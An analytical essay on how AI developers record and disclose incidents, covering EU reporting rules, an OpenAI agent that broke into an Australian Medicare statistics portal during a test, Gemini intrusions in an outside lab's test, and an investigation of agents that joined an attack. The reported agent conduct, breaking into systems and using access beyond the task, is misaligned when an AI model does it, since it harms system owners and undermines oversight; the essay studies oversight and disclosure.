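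Two companies changed their frameworks while the researchers were working, and some of the changes removed information that outsiders would need. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" without specifying which years. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer see who would decide. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but later said only that it "may notify" them. Neither company published a clear justification. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

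Written procedures for incidents were even rarer. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, including some for AI safety. OpenAI's announcement of its Frontier Governance Framework now lists incident response among the subjects covered.

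### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The EU's code of practice and reporting template call for more detail than most voluntary disclosures contain. Of the nine items that act legal lists, the initial report covers seven: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and the developer's recommendations to the authorities. The other two are an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some of the facts must record that they are missing.

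| Event | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then submits updates every four weeks and a final report, and must keep the documentation for at least five years. The five-day rule makes the code stricter on stolen weights than California's law, which doesn't require a developer to report the theft until somebody has been hurt.

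The nine items describe an incident that the developer has already classified as serious. None of them covers how many events the developer examined, which ones it excluded or who disagreed. Data on near misses reach the authorities only if the developer connects them to a serious incident. The code requires developers to look beyond their own logs, for example at media reports and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. This should bring in some events that the developer's own monitoring missed, but the developer still decides whether they qualify as serious incidents.

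The number of reports may also differ from the number of incidents. A developer may combine several similar incidents in one report if the report meets the deadline for the earliest, so an official who counts forms could count five incidents as one. The template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal, so the official could also count one incident three times.

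The public sees none of these reports, which go to the AI Office and national authorities, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. California likewise keeps incident reports and developers' summaries of internal risk confidential. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its report on the German developers' wiki, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question". Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", and publishing it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

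### The Medicare portal

An event in Australia shows how long a company can wait when no rule sets a deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the event, based on documents the government later released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

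| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering and reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The EU code accepts incomplete reports so that investigations need not delay reporting. Its five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 17 August if it had applied.

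OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The agency rated the impact as low, and a briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The rating was reasonable as a measure of the danger to patients, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI of Australia's "extreme concern". A record that kept only the severity rating would omit that an agent had broken into a government system to answer a routine question, which is important evidence about the agent even if no patient suffered.

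By mid-September, OpenAI had a disclosure rule. According to a government employee's summary of news reports, the company would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 20 and 28 August. But if OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, it also decides when the six days begin. An outsider could check compliance only if the company also published when it discovered each incident.

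At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. That number doesn't show how many other events it found and chose not to disclose.

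Australia has accepted a review's recommendation that companies be required to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation next year, along with a regulator that can test models independently. The drafters will have to define misaligned behaviour, which could include anything from a model breaking into a computer system to a chatbot ignoring a request for a short answer.

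### The Gemini intrusions

Google's disclosure depended even more on chance. Ukrainian press coverage dates its Gemini model's intrusions, which happened during an outside laboratory's test, to May 2026. Google confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months, although May and September are roughly four months apart. The shorter figure makes sense if it runs from when Google learned of the intrusions, but it then excludes the laboratory's own delay.

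California requires the developer to report an incident, and this duty begins when the developer discovers it. A laboratory that tests the developer's model may notice the incident first. A useful record would therefore give the dates when the event happened, when the tester noticed it and when the developer learned of it. If the record gives only the last date, the developer's report can look prompt even when the tester took a long time to notice the incident or tell the developer about it.

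Google may have had a good reason to stay silent, such as giving the affected companies time to repair their systems. But it had published neither a definition nor a list of excluded events, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had judged the intrusions unimportant or was still investigating.

### The limits on METR and Redwood

The terms of reference for an outside investigation determine which evidence counts, much as a legal definition does. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of the agents' behaviour around the Hugging Face breach, and could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how far the company's security had failed or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

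The investigation covered 18 days starting on 26 June, so it left out the irregular activity that OpenAI had noticed in May, the Medicare breach a week before that period, and almost all of the agents' edits to the German wiki. The breach and the edits came from other tests, so the researchers might not have looked at them anyway. But someone who read the investigation as an account of OpenAI's summer would miss both.

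The investigation still produced good evidence about the agents, including how many found the message board and how many joined the attack. Its narrow question probably helped the researchers finish by late August. The researchers also disclosed the investigation's limits, so readers can tell that the lack of criticism of OpenAI's safeguards doesn't mean they were found to work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the report left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

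An investigator's report should state who chose the period and subjects it covers, what the investigator asked for but did not get, and whether the company could change the text. The EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after a serious incident, as GovAI observes, so the company can set these terms.

### Objections to disclosure

Publishing details of an incident can help attackers, which is a good reason to delay a public announcement until engineers have fixed the flaw. The flaw in the Medicare portal was still open when OpenAI sent its email, and the agency did not take the portal offline until 15 September. The agency's chief information security officer wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. But the risk of helping attackers can't explain the 29 days in which OpenAI had documented the breach and the agency, which could have fixed the flaw,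 did not know about it.

A confidential annex would deal with most of this objection. The sample record above contains nothing that would help a hacker, and the exploit, the victims' names and the logs could go in an annex that only a regulator sees. Companies might move everything awkward into the annex, so the public part should list each item withheld, with the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

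Lawyers will worry more about the borderline cases and the dissenting opinions. If the supplier in the sample record had sued, its lawyers would have started with the reviewer who thought the event was reportable. If companies expect this, they may stop writing such opinions down, and even a regulator with full access would find no record of them. The European Commission has promised that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

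Legislators could limit a safe harbour to reports filed on time and let courts examine the underlying logs and the event. A company then could not escape liability for an accident by reporting it. This would work only if companies kept the logs. Fifteen US states have already demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web, and a rule on what to keep would make such demands less necessary.

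Disclosure could also make evaluators less candid. If a company publishes the names of those who dissent, some will keep quiet, and managers may prefer to appoint people who rarely object. Publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons, without names, would preserve most of the information. In a team of three, colleagues will still guess who dissented, so staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. The European Commission has created confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

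The cost of searching is a further objection, at least for smaller companies. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its review of possible misalignment incidents, which would come to over $180 million a year. A small developer can't spend that much, but it can read a random sample of its runs and publish the size of the sample.

Independent auditors could check a record without making its contents public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia promised controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026. How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor may examine. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that mandate could confirm that staff had filled in every form, but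 not that they had classified the events correctly.

An auditor can check the classifications quickly. If a company has excluded many events and 5% of those exclusions are wrong, an auditor who reviews 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditor should also draw a sample from the raw logs, because the company's list of exclusions contains only events that somebody noticed.
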